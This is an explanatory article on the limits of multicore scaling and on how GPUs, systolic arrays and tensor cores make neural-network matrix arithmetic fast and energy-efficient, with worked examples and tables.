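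Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, used measurements to argue against machines with many processors, and the paper does not contain the formula now called Amdahl's law. The measurements showed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, a share that had hardly changed in ten years. Amdahl thought this work was sequential, and that specialists might cut it by a factor of two but probably not three. By these estimates, any parallel machine would be limited to five to seven times the speed of a single processor.

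Amdahl also had an economic argument. Under Grosch's law, a rule of the time, a computer's performance grew as the square of its cost, so twice the hardware in one machine would make it four times as fast. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware and be only 1.8 times as fast. By 2004 the economics had reversed. Under Pollack's rule, doubling the hardware in a core made it 1.4 times as fast, so two cores were the better buy for any work that could use both, although Amdahl's argument about serial work still held.

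### Gustafson's reply

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups that seemed to contradict that law. At Sandia National Laboratories, a machine with 1,024 processors ran simulations of a beam under stress, surface waves and an unstable fluid flow, with speed-ups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016. Serial work made up 0.4–0.8% of these programs, which under Amdahl's law would limit the speed-ups to between about 110 and 200.

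This happened because the problems had grown with the machine. Amdahl's law assumes that users run the same problem on more processors to finish sooner. Gustafson argued that hardly anyone does this outside academic research. Given a bigger machine, scientists use a finer grid or simulate more steps, and wait about as long as before. The extra work is mostly parallel, while serial jobs such as loading the program take about the same time. If s′ is the serial share of the running time on N processors, a single processor would take s′ + (1 − s′)N times as long to solve the enlarged problem. With s′ at 5% and 1,000 processors, the speed-up is about 950.

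The two laws agree when both serial percentages are shares of the time one processor would take. In that example, one processor would spend 0.05 units of time on serial work out of about 950, a serial share of 0.005%. Amdahl's formula with that share also gives a speedup of about 950. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, makes this point in general and calls the two laws identical. The disagreement is about whether people want a faster computer to finish a fixed calculation sooner, which Amdahl's law limits, or to run a larger one, which it may not limit.

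*Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) points out that doing 1,000 times the work usually means solving a problem much less than 1,000 times as large. In a weather simulation, halving the distance between grid points in all three dimensions gives eight times as many points. The time steps usually have to halve too, so the work grows 16-fold. With 1,000 times the computing power, the grid can therefore be only about 5.6 times as fine.

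### The dark-silicon forecast

By 2011 most computer architects expected the number of cores to keep doubling. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) asked how much faster real programs would get if it did. They forecast that dark silicon, the part of a chip that has to stay switched off, would soon make up half of a typical processor.

The study used two scenarios for the transistors. The chip industry's official roadmap projected that clock frequency would rise 3.85-fold over the five generations from 45 nanometres to 8 nanometres, while a more cautious projection by Borkar put the rise at 1.34-fold. For the cores, the study collected the power and performance of 152 processors and fitted curves to the most efficient Intel and AMD designs at 45 nanometres. On those curves, one core with a test score of 30 needs 17.8 watts, while three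 cores that each score 10 need a total of 12.4 watts. But the three small cores take up more area, 28 square millimetres compared with 22.

The study used PARSEC, a set of twelve test programs in which 75% to 99.99% of the work could run in parallel. It tried about 800 chip designs, from a few large cores to many tiny ones, and kept the fastest for each program. Every design had to fit within 111 square millimetres and 125 watts, the area and power of the four cores in a 2008 Intel processor.

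In the roadmap scenario, the average program ran 7.9 times as fast by 2024, compared with 3.7 times in Borkar's scenario. Doubling performance every generation would have made it 32 times as fast. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues describe the shortfall as a nearly 24-fold gap, but they got that figure by subtracting 7.9 from 32, and the ratio is about four to one. In the roadmap scenario, 21% of the chip was dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8 nanometres.

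The end of Dennard scaling causes most of the dark silicon. In Borkar's scenario, a core shrunk from 45 to 8 nanometres takes about a thirty-second of the area but still uses 22% of the power. The chip has room for 32 times as many cores but only enough power for 4.5 times as many. Designers can use some, but not all, of the leftover space for bigger or more efficient cores.

Lack of parallel work was the other cause. When the researchers raised the power limit to 500 watts, eight of the twelve programs still sped up no more than tenfold. When they kept the original power limit and made the programs 99% parallel, most sped up only about 15-fold. Programs therefore could not have used some of the "dark" silicon even with enough power.

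*Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (2013), a later version by the same group, keeps the 7.9-fold forecast but applies it to the ten years from 2008 instead of the period to 2024. This raises the annual gain from 16% to 23%. The group expected 8-nanometre chips by 2018 because manufacturers were moving through the generations faster than the roadmap had assumed.

### How the forecast turned out

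A direct test would require running the twelve programs on a new chip with the old limits on area and power, but clock frequency gives a partial check. The 2008 processor ran at 3.2 gigahertz, and Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024 peaks at 6.2 gigahertz, a rise of at most 1.9-fold. That is closer to Borkar's projection than to the roadmap's, which the researchers had called much too optimistic.

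Core counts grew, but partly because manufacturers exceeded the limits assumed in the model. The best conventional designs in the forecast typically had fewer than 64 cores. Intel's 2024 desktop chip fits the forecast, with 24 cores. AMD's largest server processor of the same year has 192, but it uses up to 500 watts. Such a processor suits a data centre, where thousands of users' requests arrive at once and can run on different cores. Amdahl's law therefore does not limit this work in the way it limits a single program.

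GPUs did far better than the forecast. A GPU is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time, originally designed for drawing graphics. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) estimates that the peak 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's top data-centre chips grew 68.7% a year, close to the pace of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s. The forecast for the average PARSEC program was 16% a year. These are different measures, since few programs reach a GPU's peak speed, but the difference is too large for that alone to explain.

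Yet in the 2011 model, GPU-like chips did worse than conventional ones, with an average gain of only 2.7-fold. This was mainly because the model used PARSEC programs, which have serial stretches that small cores run slowly and make irregular demands on memory. Ray tracing, a graphics task in which the computer follows millions of separate rays of light, can run almost entirely in parallel. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried it instead, the best 8-nanometre chip had 4,864 cores and only 8% of it was dark.

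Specialised chips also differed from the model's chips, which had only general-purpose cores on the 2008 efficiency curves. The model left out units designed for one kind of arithmetic, which do the same operation for less energy. It also assumed a fixed power budget, which specialised chips did not keep to. The researchers noted that the power of real GPUs was already gradually rising, and in lecture slides from 2026 Hennessy observes that peak GPU arithmetic has been easier to increase than arithmetic per watt. Some of the growth since 2011 has come from each chip using more power.

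The forecast was that general-purpose multicore chips would disappoint and that designers would need much more efficient kinds of processor. That is roughly what happened, so the success of GPUs does not show that the forecast was wrong about ordinary programs. Hennessy says that the performance of conventional processors levelled off after about 2012. He also thinks specialised chips are near the end of their first decade of easy gains.

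### Single-thread performance since 2004

Faster cores can still speed up a program's serial steps, so single-thread performance matters even on a chip with hundreds of cores. It grew by more than 50% a year before 2004, and estimates of how much that growth has slowed since then vary with the measure.

| Source | Measure | Growth per year before 2004 | Growth per year after 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
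| National Research Council | Clock frequency | 58% | 7% |
| *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* | Test programs, whole numbers | 52% | 21% |
| *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* | Test programs, fractional numbers | 64% | 21% |

The National Research Council's figures come from a chart that uses clock frequency as a proxy for performance and includes a forecast to 2020. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) uses 5,052 published SPEC results from 715 processor models. On integer programs, mainstream processors became 28 times as fast between 1996 and 2004, and 4.6 times as fast over the next eight years. If the earlier rate had continued, the 2012 processors would have been about six times as fast as they were.

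The 21% figure is probably too high for hardware alone. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* draws its trend line by eye, and it also quotes an estimate of about 5% a year from Bill Dally of Nvidia. Compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, can also distort the scores by spreading a supposedly single-threaded test over several cores, and the analysis leaves out the six tests that benefit most. Danowitz and colleagues found that the score on one of these tests, Libquantum, rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware.

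Even so, designers got each core to do more work per clock cycle. In the SPEC data, a 2.9-gigahertz Intel chip from 2011 is nearly four times as fast as a 3.2-gigahertz Pentium 4 from 2004. Danowitz and colleagues attribute the gain to changes such as adding execution units and moving the memory controller onto the processor chip.

More recent figures are harder to compare. In 2026 SPEC replaced its test programs, and the hardware site ServeTheHome ran the new ones on three processors. The fastest single core, an Arm design in a small Nvidia computer, ran at 5.5 times the speed of SPEC's reference machine, which dates from about 2018. That machine is a server with an Ampere eMAG processor, identifiable by its score of exactly 1.00 in SPEC's results. The difference in speed amounts to growth of about 24% a year, but growth among the fastest processors must have been lower, because the eMAG's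 cores were slow even for 2018.

Better data may come from a new database of conventional processors and GPUs by Neil Thompson's group at CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, and the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. They planned to release it in November 2026. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) includes an early chart of transistor counts in conventional processors from 1975 to 2025. The counts have fallen behind a doubling every two years, so designers of these processors now have fewer new transistors to turn into cores than if Moore's law had held.

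## How graphics processors and matrix units compute

GPUs did much better than the 2011 forecast for multicore chips, largely because engineers had designed them for a different kind of work. A CPU (central processing unit), the conventional processor that runs a computer's operating system and most of its programs, is built to finish each stream of instructions as soon as possible. A GPU has to finish millions of small, similar calculations in time for the next frame of a video game, and how long any one of them takes hardly matters.

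### From games to general computing

Games represent scenes as triangles. For every frame, the graphics hardware calculates where each triangle's corners fall on the screen, which pixels the triangle covers, and what colour each pixel should be. One pixel's colour rarely depends on another's, so the hardware can compute many pixels at the same time. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels that shows 60 frames a second needs about 124 million pixel colours a second.

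Graphics hardware began as a specialist product. ACM SIGGRAPH's *The Eras of GPU Development* (2025) lists its uses up to 1999 as computer-aided design, simulation, special effects and games. *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* (Dally, Keckler and Kirk, 2021) describes early flight-simulator systems that filled several racks. By the 1990s Moore's law had made the circuits cheap enough for home computers, and more than 60 companies formed to sell 3-D graphics chips for PC games. One was Nvidia, where Dally, Keckler and Kirk have all worked.

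Nvidia's first successful chip, released in 1997, coloured the pixels and left the calculations for triangle corners to the CPU. Its next chips worked on several pixels at once. In 1999 the GeForce 256, which Nvidia called a graphics processing unit, took over the corner calculations as well. Graphics chips were therefore already parallel while CPU clock speeds were still rising fast.

These chips could do only the calculations built into their circuits. Game developers wanted more varied effects, so Nvidia let them write shaders, short programs that the chip runs once for every corner (from 2001) or every pixel (from 2002). Scientists then saw the chips as a cheap way to do arithmetic. According to Dally and colleagues, a GeForce 6, from Nvidia's 2004 generation, had a peak speed of 108 billion FLOP/s, compared with 8 billion for a CPU at the time. To use that speed, scientists had to write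 their calculations as instructions for drawing an image. They supplied the data as textures, the images that games paste onto surfaces, and read the answer from the colours of the pixels.

CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, let programmers run general computations on a GPU without presenting them as graphics work. Nvidia launched it with the G80 chip in November 2006 and released it to the public in 2007. A programmer writes, in a language like C, what one thread (a single stream of instructions) should do, and the GPU runs thousands of copies on different data. CUDA drew on Brook, a language for an experimental parallel processor. Brook's main developer, Ian Buck, had joined Nvidia in 2004.

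But most scientific programs were serial, so Kirk, then Nvidia's chief scientist, helped start a university course in parallel programming. The G80 also lacked the 64-bit arithmetic many scientists needed. Nvidia improved support for it in 2010, and in 2012 a machine with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs became the world's fastest supercomputer. By then some neural-network researchers were using GPUs too.

The stall in clock speeds made the case for rewriting programs to run on GPUs much stronger, although it did not produce the GPU itself, because waiting for a faster CPU now took much longer. *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing* (Hennessy, 2019) puts the long-run improvement in microprocessors at 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, an unchanged CPU program would have made up the GeForce 6's 13.5-fold advantage in about eight years. At the 5% to 21% a year estimated for a single core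 after 2004, it would need between 14 and 53 years. The comparison overstates the GPU's advantage for most programs, since few reach its peak speed.

### Where the transistors go

A CPU core uses only a small part of its area for arithmetic. Much of the core holds caches, branch predictors, and circuits that reorder instructions so that some can run while others wait for data. These shorten or avoid the delays that a single stream of instructions keeps running into. GPU designers omit most of this hardware or make it much smaller, and use the space for arithmetic units and wide connections to memory.

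In a lecture on GPU architecture, Black-Schaffer compares four large CPU cores with 64 small GPU processors. Each CPU core completes about two instructions per clock cycle at 3 gigahertz, so the four together complete about 24 billion instructions a second. Each GPU processor completes one per cycle at 1.5 gigahertz, for a total of 96 billion a second. The GPU therefore has about four times the total throughput, although a CPU core runs a single stream of instructions about four times as fast as a GPU processor does.

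*The Programmable GPU Core* (Fatahalian, 2011) compares a four-core Intel CPU with an AMD GPU. The CPU had 730 million transistors and a peak of about 100 billion FLOP/s, while the GPU had 2.2 billion transistors and a peak of about 2.7 trillion FLOP/s. Per transistor, the GPU's peak arithmetic speed was about nine times the CPU's.

GPU makers often count each arithmetic unit as a core, which inflates their core counts. The nearest equivalent of a CPU core is what Nvidia calls a streaming multiprocessor, which has many arithmetic units, some fast memory and its own circuits for handling instructions.

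### Thirty-two threads and one instruction

A multiprocessor in an Nvidia GPU runs threads in groups of 32, which Nvidia calls warps. Suppose a program brightens a photograph by multiplying the value of every pixel by 1.2, with one thread for each pixel. A group goes through the following steps:

1. The multiprocessor fetches and decodes a load instruction once, for the whole group.
2. Each thread works out the address of its own pixel. The 32 pixels lie side by side in memory, so the chip combines the requests into a few wide reads.
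3. The values arrive in the threads' registers, small and very fast stores near the arithmetic units. Each thread has its own.
4. The multiprocessor fetches and decodes a multiply instruction once, and the arithmetic units apply it to 32 different values.
5. A store instruction, again shared by the group, sends the 32 results back to memory.

Between the second and third steps the group may wait for hundreds of ticks. A CPU uses its caches to avoid most such waits, while a GPU works on other groups during them. The multiprocessor holds many groups at once, and in each tick it can run any group whose data has arrived. Switching takes no extra time because every group's registers stay on the chip and don't have to be saved or reloaded.

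Suppose data takes 400 ticks to arrive, and a group has 10 ticks of arithmetic to do between one request and the next. A multiprocessor with a single group would be busy for 10 ticks in every 410, or 2.4% of the time. With 41 groups it would always be busy, because the other 40 provide 400 ticks of work while one waits. Those 41 groups of 32 threads make 1,312 threads on one multiprocessor, and none of them finishes any sooner than it would alone. They also need a lot of register space. If each thread needs twice as many registers, only half as many groups fit, and the arithmetic units may sit idle again.

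Switching between threads hides the delay in fetching data but does not increase memory bandwidth. The G80 could do 346 billion floating-point operations and move 86 billion bytes to or from memory each second. To keep the chip busy, a program therefore needed an arithmetic intensity (operations per byte moved) of about four, or about 16 operations for each four-byte number.

### When threads take different branches

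Threads in a group can follow different paths through a program, but they share one instruction at a time. If some threads take one side of a branch and the rest take the other, the multiprocessor runs the two sides one after the other. While it runs each side, it switches off the threads that took the other side, so their arithmetic units do no useful work.

In an example shader, every pixel needs 10 instructions, and then a pixel in shadow needs 10 more and a lit pixel 40 more. The table shows how many instruction steps one group of 32 pixels takes.

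| Pixels in the group | Steps | Share of arithmetic slots doing useful work |
|---|---|---|
| 32 in shadow | 10 + 10 = 20 | 100% |
| 32 lit | 10 + 40 = 50 | 100% |
| 16 in shadow, 16 lit | 10 + 10 + 40 = 60 | 58% |
| 31 in shadow, 1 lit | 10 + 10 + 40 = 60 | 35% |

If one pixel in a group is lit and the rest are in shadow, the group takes three times as long as it would if all were in shadow. In the worst case, all 32 threads follow different paths of equal length, and the group runs at 1/32 of its full speed.

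Different groups can take different branches without taking extra time. Suppose two groups process 32 lit and 32 shadowed pixels. If each group has 16 of each, each takes 60 steps, for a total of 120. If a programmer sorts the pixels so that one group is all lit and the other all in shadow, the groups take 50 and 20 steps, for a total of 70. Neighbouring pixels in a picture usually fall on the same surface in the same light, so many groups need no sorting. A program whose threads make unrelated decisions gains much less from a GPU.

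### What an instruction costs in energy

Sharing an instruction among 32 arithmetic units saves chip area because they need only one set of control circuits. It also saves energy, which matters more on a chip that has reached its power limit. Horowitz (2014) argued that further gains under that limit would need specialised computing engines, and the energy figures from that work have become a standard reference for chip designers. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) reproduces these figures for a 45-nanometre process in picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

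| Operation | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit whole numbers | 0.03 |
| Add two 16-bit fractional numbers | 0.4 |
| Multiply two 16-bit fractional numbers | 1.1 |
| Add two 32-bit fractional numbers | 0.9 |
| Multiply two 32-bit fractional numbers | 3.7 |
| Read 32 bits from a small on-chip memory (8 kilobytes) | 5 |
| Read 32 bits from a separate memory chip | 640 |

Fetching one number from a memory chip takes as much energy as about 170 multiplications of 32-bit numbers. Most of that energy goes into driving signals along wires, which are longer in a bigger memory. Pedram, Richardson and colleagues (2016) give a rule of thumb in *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* that the energy of an access grows with the square root of the memory's size, so reading from a memory four times as large takes twice as much energy. They calculate that more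 than 99% of accesses must stay on the processor chip to keep the separate memory chips from dominating energy use.

Adding more arithmetic units does not reduce the energy used by each memory access. Pedram and colleagues estimate that memory uses well over half of the power in CPU systems, so even if arithmetic used no energy, such a system would be less than twice as efficient.

Handling the instruction itself also takes a lot of energy. *Efficient Embedded Computing* (Dally, Balfour and colleagues, 2008) broke down the energy use of a simple processor of the kind found in phones and cameras. Supplying instructions took 42% of the energy, supplying data 28%, and clock and control logic 24%. Arithmetic took the remaining 6%, but more than a third of that was overhead, such as counting the passes through a loop, so only about 3.5% of the energy went into arithmetic that the program was meant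 to do.

A core that reorders instructions uses even more energy per instruction. In measurements reproduced in DeHon's lecture slides (2017), a simple integer instruction uses 50–80 picojoules on a small Arm core and 200–450 on a large one that reorders instructions. Dally takes 250 picojoules as typical of the large core and compares it with the 0.032 picojoules that a 16-bit addition needs in the same 28-nanometre process. By that estimate, 99.99% of the energy is not spent on the addition.

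The figures for the simple processor give a rough idea of how much energy threads can save by sharing an instruction. For each 10-picojoule arithmetic operation, the processor used about 70 picojoules to supply instructions and 47 to supply data. Leaving out the clock and control logic, 32 separate operations would use 32 × 127, or 4,064 picojoules. If they shared one instruction, the total would fall to 70 + 32 × 57, or 1,894 picojoules, which is less than half as much. Each thread would still need its own data, and supplying it would account for about 80% of the remaining energy.

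Designers can save more energy by making each instruction do more arithmetic. Dally estimates that a GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch its operands, the numbers it works on, and compares this overhead for four instructions that Nvidia introduced over the years. The last column below shows the energy per operation, calculated by adding the 30 picojoules to the energy of the arithmetic and dividing by the number of operations.

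| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic energy | Overhead, as Dally gives it | Total energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and one addition, 16-bit | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 2,000% | 15.8 pJ |
| Four multiplications, with the products added up, 16-bit | 8 | 6 pJ | 500% | 4.5 pJ |
| Multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, 16-bit | 128 | 110 pJ | 22% | 1.1 pJ |
| Multiply two 8 × 8 matrices, 8-bit | 1,024 | 160 pJ | 16% | 0.2 pJ |

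The first two percentages give the overhead relative to the arithmetic energy. The last two are too low for that (30 is 27% of 110) and seem to be the overhead's share of total energy. Either way, going from the first instruction to the third cuts the energy per operation about 14-fold, although the arithmetic itself uses no less energy per operation. The fourth instruction also saves energy by using numbers with fewer bits.

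### Matrix units

The last two instructions in the table run on a matrix unit, a block of circuits that multiplies whole matrices. Matrix multiplication uses each number many times, so a unit that does a large piece of it at once can fetch a number once and reuse it. One way to build such a unit is a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that pass numbers to their neighbours.

Kung (1982), in *Why Systolic Architectures?*, explains the purpose of systolic arrays with a calculation. If a link to memory carries 10 million bytes a second and every operation needs two bytes, the machine can do at most 5 million operations a second, however fast its arithmetic is. If each number passes through six cells and every cell uses it, the same link supports 30 million operations a second. Kung compares the memory to a heart that pumps data through the cells, and the array to a car assembly line.

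In the following example, four cells, each storing one weight, multiply pairs of inputs by a 2 × 2 matrix. The first number of each pair enters the top row from the left, and the second enters the bottom row from the left one tick later. In each tick, a cell multiplies its input by its weight, adds any sum from above, passes the new sum down and passes the input to the right. The first pair is 10 and 1, and the second pair, one tick behind, is 7 and 6.

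| Tick | Top left (weight 2) | Top right (weight 4) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 × 2 = 20 | | | |
| 2 | 7 × 2 = 14 | 10 × 4 = 40 | 20 + 1 × 3 = **23** | |
| 3 | | 7 × 4 = 28 | 14 + 6 × 3 = **32** | 40 + 1 × 5 = **45** |
| 4 | | | | 28 + 6 × 5 = **58** |

The results, in bold, leave from the bottom row. They are 23 and 45 for the first pair and 32 and 58 for the second. Each input comes from memory once and is used in two multiplications. The weights stay in place, and the running totals pass from cell to cell without going through a register file or memory. With a longer stream of inputs, all four cells would be busy in almost every tick.

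Kung argued in 1982 that the prices of computer components were falling much more quickly than their speed was rising, so any major gain in speed would have to come from many units working together. CPU clock speeds then rose for another two decades, and Jouppi (2025) recalls in *Architectures for the AI Era* that mainstream computer designers largely forgot systolic arrays during that time.

Jouppi was one of the architects who brought them back, in Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Google started the project in late 2013 and had the chips running in its data centres in 2015. The array has 256 rows and 256 columns, so 65,536 cells can each do a multiplication and an addition every clock cycle, while only 256 new inputs enter from the side. Jouppi says the design uses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold. The chip delivered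 over ten times the performance per dollar of the alternatives at the time, counting the cost of buying and running it. It could only run networks already trained on other machines, but Google built the next version for training as well.

Nvidia added matrix units, which it calls tensor cores, to its GPUs in 2017. A tensor core instruction multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the result to a third. The two multiplied matrices contain 32 numbers in total, and each number is used in four multiplications. Separate multiply instructions would have to fetch 128 numbers for the same 64 products. *Deep Learning Hardware* (Dally, 2022) gives the 2017 chip's peak as 15 trillion FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 125 trillion on the tensor cores, which multiply 16-bit numbers. The previous chip's ordinary units ran twice as fast at 16 bits as at 32. If the same held for the 2017 chip, the smaller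 numbers account for a factor of two in the speedup and the tensor cores for a factor of about four.

A large array uses each number more often than a small one does, but it is harder to fill. A 64 × 64 matrix occupies only a sixteenth of the cells in the TPU's 256 × 256 array, but it divides exactly into 4 × 4 blocks that fill a smaller unit. Matrix units of any size do not help with many tasks. As Kung pointed out, adding two matrices uses each number only once, so an array cannot speed up the addition without a faster connection to memory.

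Google designed its chip around one operation, while Nvidia added that operation to a processor that can also run other programs. Dally and colleagues argue that tensor cores make a GPU as efficient as a dedicated chip. Dally's own figures support this for instruction handling. The overhead is 30 picojoules for every 110 of arithmetic, so eliminating it would save only 21% of the combined energy. The figures exclude the energy needed to fetch the matrices from memory, which both kinds of chip must do.

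On current chips, moving data can take far more energy than computing with it. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* that the logic for one multiplication and addition uses 0.1–5 picojoules, while memory access and data movement use up to hundreds of picojoules for each number. Their estimate for whole GPU and TPU systems, 10–100 picojoules per operation, seems too high for matrix multiplication. According to Dally, Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, has a peak of about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at 700 watts, or 0.7 picojoules per operation. A program drawing full power would have to run at less than a tenth of that peak to use even 10 picojoules per operation.

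## Why neural networks suit parallel arithmetic

A chip with thousands of arithmetic units helps only programs that can keep those units busy. Most of the programs in the dark-silicon forecast could not do this even with extra power, but neural networks can because nearly all of their work is matrix multiplication.

### A layer as a matrix multiplication

The four-cell systolic array described earlier computed a small neural-network layer. The layer has two units, one with weights 2 and 3 and the other with weights 4 and 5, and the array calculated each unit's weighted sum for two examples.

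To do all of this at once, put the weights in a matrix W with one row for each unit, and the examples in a matrix X with one column for each example. The product

Y = WX

then has a row for each unit and a column for each example. Here W has rows (2, 3) and (4, 5), X has columns (10, 1) and (7, 6), and Y has columns (23, 45) and (32, 58). The examples in X form a batch. For a layer with n inputs and m units and a batch of b examples, the product takes about 2mnb operations, half of them multiplications and half additions. Applying the simple function to each sum takes only mb more steps.

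Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, ran a network on a graphics card by collecting many inputs and replacing the separate sums with one matrix product.

Image networks need an extra step because they usually apply the same small grid of weights at every position in a picture, an operation called convolution. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, turned this into a matrix product by "unrolling" the picture. If the picture is 28 × 28 pixels and each grid has 5 × 5 weights, a grid fits in 576 positions, and the program copies the 25 pixels at each position into a column of the matrix X. With 20 different grids, the layer becomes a 20 × 25 matrix times a 25 × 576 matrix. The copying turns 784 pixels into 14,400 numbers, but programmers already knew how to multiply matrices very fast. Caffe,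 a widely used program for building neural networks, uses the same method, and BAIR's *Caffeinated Convolution* notes that Chellapilla and colleagues had arrived at it independently.

Matrix products take up most of real networks' running time. Warden (2015), in *Why GEMM is at the heart of deep learning*, reproduces measurements for the design of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, in which the layers that use matrix multiplication took 89% of the time on a CPU and 95% on a GPU. The matrices in language models are much larger. According to Mamaluy and colleagues, one kind of layer in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 12,288 inputs and 49,152 units, so each output takes about 24,600 operations before the simple function is applied. A training batch contains 512 passages of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), so X has about a million columns.

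### Training uses the same operation

To train a layer, the program needs to know how the error in the final output depends on each of the layer's weights. It starts at the last layer and works backwards. Each layer receives a matrix D from the layer after it, with one number for each unit and example. The number shows how much the error would rise if that unit's sum rose slightly. The layer then needs two more products:

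- WᵀD gives the corresponding numbers for the layer's inputs, which the program passes to the layer before. (Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped.)
- DXᵀ gives the slope for each weight, added up over all the examples in the batch.

Suppose the two units receive 1 and −2 for the example with inputs 10 and 1. The number for the first input is 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6, and the number for the second is 3 × 1 + 5 × (−2) = −7. The slopes are 1 × 10 = 10 and 1 × 1 = 1 for the first unit's weights, and −20 and −2 for the second unit's. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction opposite to its slope.

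Each of these backward products takes the same 2mnb operations as the forward product, so training on a batch takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the network on it. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) measured all three products on a gaming GPU, the GTX 680. The forward product ran at 885 billion FLOP/s, and the two backward products ran at 808 and 702 billion. Ordinary multiplication of similarly sized matrices ran at 1,080 billion.

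### Independent sums and predictable steps

The product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices has a million entries, and none depends on another. A GPU can therefore compute thousands of them at once, in any order.

The 1,000 multiplications within one result are also independent, but the program has to add up their products. This addition was awkward on early graphics cards, where the calculation for one pixel could not use the result for another. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) made several passes over the data, each adding up part of every sum. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used a later card. Each thread added up 32 products, and a second routine then combined the partial sums.

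The steps of a matrix product depend only on the sizes of the matrices, not on the numbers in them. All 32 threads in a group can therefore follow the same path, so the chip loses no time to branches, and the programmer can plan every memory access in advance. Replacing negative numbers with zero needs no branch either, because a single instruction can return the larger of two numbers. If a layer's size is not a multiple of 32, the program can fill the gap with zeros, as Cireşan and colleagues did. This wastes a few multiplications but keeps all the threads on the same path.

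### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

Independent work is not enough to keep a GPU busy, because the numbers also have to arrive from memory in time. The roofline model uses a program's arithmetic intensity (operations per byte moved to or from memory) to calculate the highest speed it can reach:

maximum speed = the smaller of peak arithmetic speed and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

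On a graph of maximum speed against intensity, the line rises and then goes flat. A program on the rising part is bandwidth-bound, so more arithmetic units would not make it faster, while a program on the flat part is compute-bound.

Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, and Dally gives its memory bandwidth as 3.4 trillion bytes a second. To reach the chip's peak speed, a program needs an intensity of at least 10¹⁵ / (3.4 × 10¹²), or about 294 operations per byte. That is almost 600 operations for each two-byte number. Programs on the G80 of 2006 needed only about 16 per number. The requirement has risen because arithmetic speed has grown much more than memory bandwidth.

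Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes 2 billion operations. The two matrices and their product contain 3 million numbers, or 6 million bytes. If each number moves only once, the intensity is 333 operations per byte, just enough to keep the H100 busy. For larger square matrices, the intensity rises in proportion to their width, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the width and the amount of data grows with its square.

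Multiplying a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix by a single vector takes 2 million operations on about a million numbers, or two operations per number. The intensity is about 1, and the H100 can reach only 0.3% of its peak speed. The next table shows the range between these two cases for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units that processes batches of different sizes.

| Examples in the batch | Operations | Bytes moved | Operations per byte | Shortest possible time | Share of peak speed |
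|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 2.0 million | 1.0 | 0.59 microseconds | 0.3% |
| 10 | 20 million | 2.0 million | 9.8 | 0.60 microseconds | 3% |
| 100 | 200 million | 2.4 million | 83 | 0.71 microseconds | 28% |
| 1,000 | 2 billion | 6.0 million | 333 | 2.0 microseconds | 100% |

Processing a hundred examples takes only 20% longer than processing one, because the chip spends most of the time fetching the weights, which it has to do either way. Enlarging a batch therefore adds little time on a GPU, up to a point, and during training there are always more examples to add. When a trained language model produces text, however, it multiplies its matrices by a single vector for each new token, as Mamaluy and colleagues point out. A company running the model can do more arithmetic for each weight fetched by answering many users at once.

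These figures assume the best case, in which the chip keeps each number nearby until every calculation that needs it has finished, so the number moves only once. If a program fetched two numbers from memory for every multiplication and addition, the intensity would be 0.5 even for large matrices. Programmers avoid this by cutting the matrices into blocks that fit into on-chip memory. With blocks of 100 × 100, the chip fetches each input to the 1,000 × 1,000 product from memory 10 times instead of 1,000, and the intensity is about 48. The H100 needs larger blocks to reach its peak.

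### Tolerance of rounding errors

Neural networks also work with imprecise numbers. Each unit adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and rounding errors in different directions partly cancel out. The sum of independent errors typically grows with the square root of their number, so a thousand errors add up to about 32 times the size of one. A network that recognises images only needs to give the right answer the highest score, so small errors in the scores rarely matter.

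Because neural networks tolerate low-precision numbers, chip designers can fit in more arithmetic units. In the 45-nanometre process that Dally uses for comparison, a multiplier for 32-bit fractional numbers takes up 7,700 square micrometres, one for 16-bit fractional numbers 1,640, and one for 8-bit whole numbers 282. Shorter numbers also mean fewer bytes to move.

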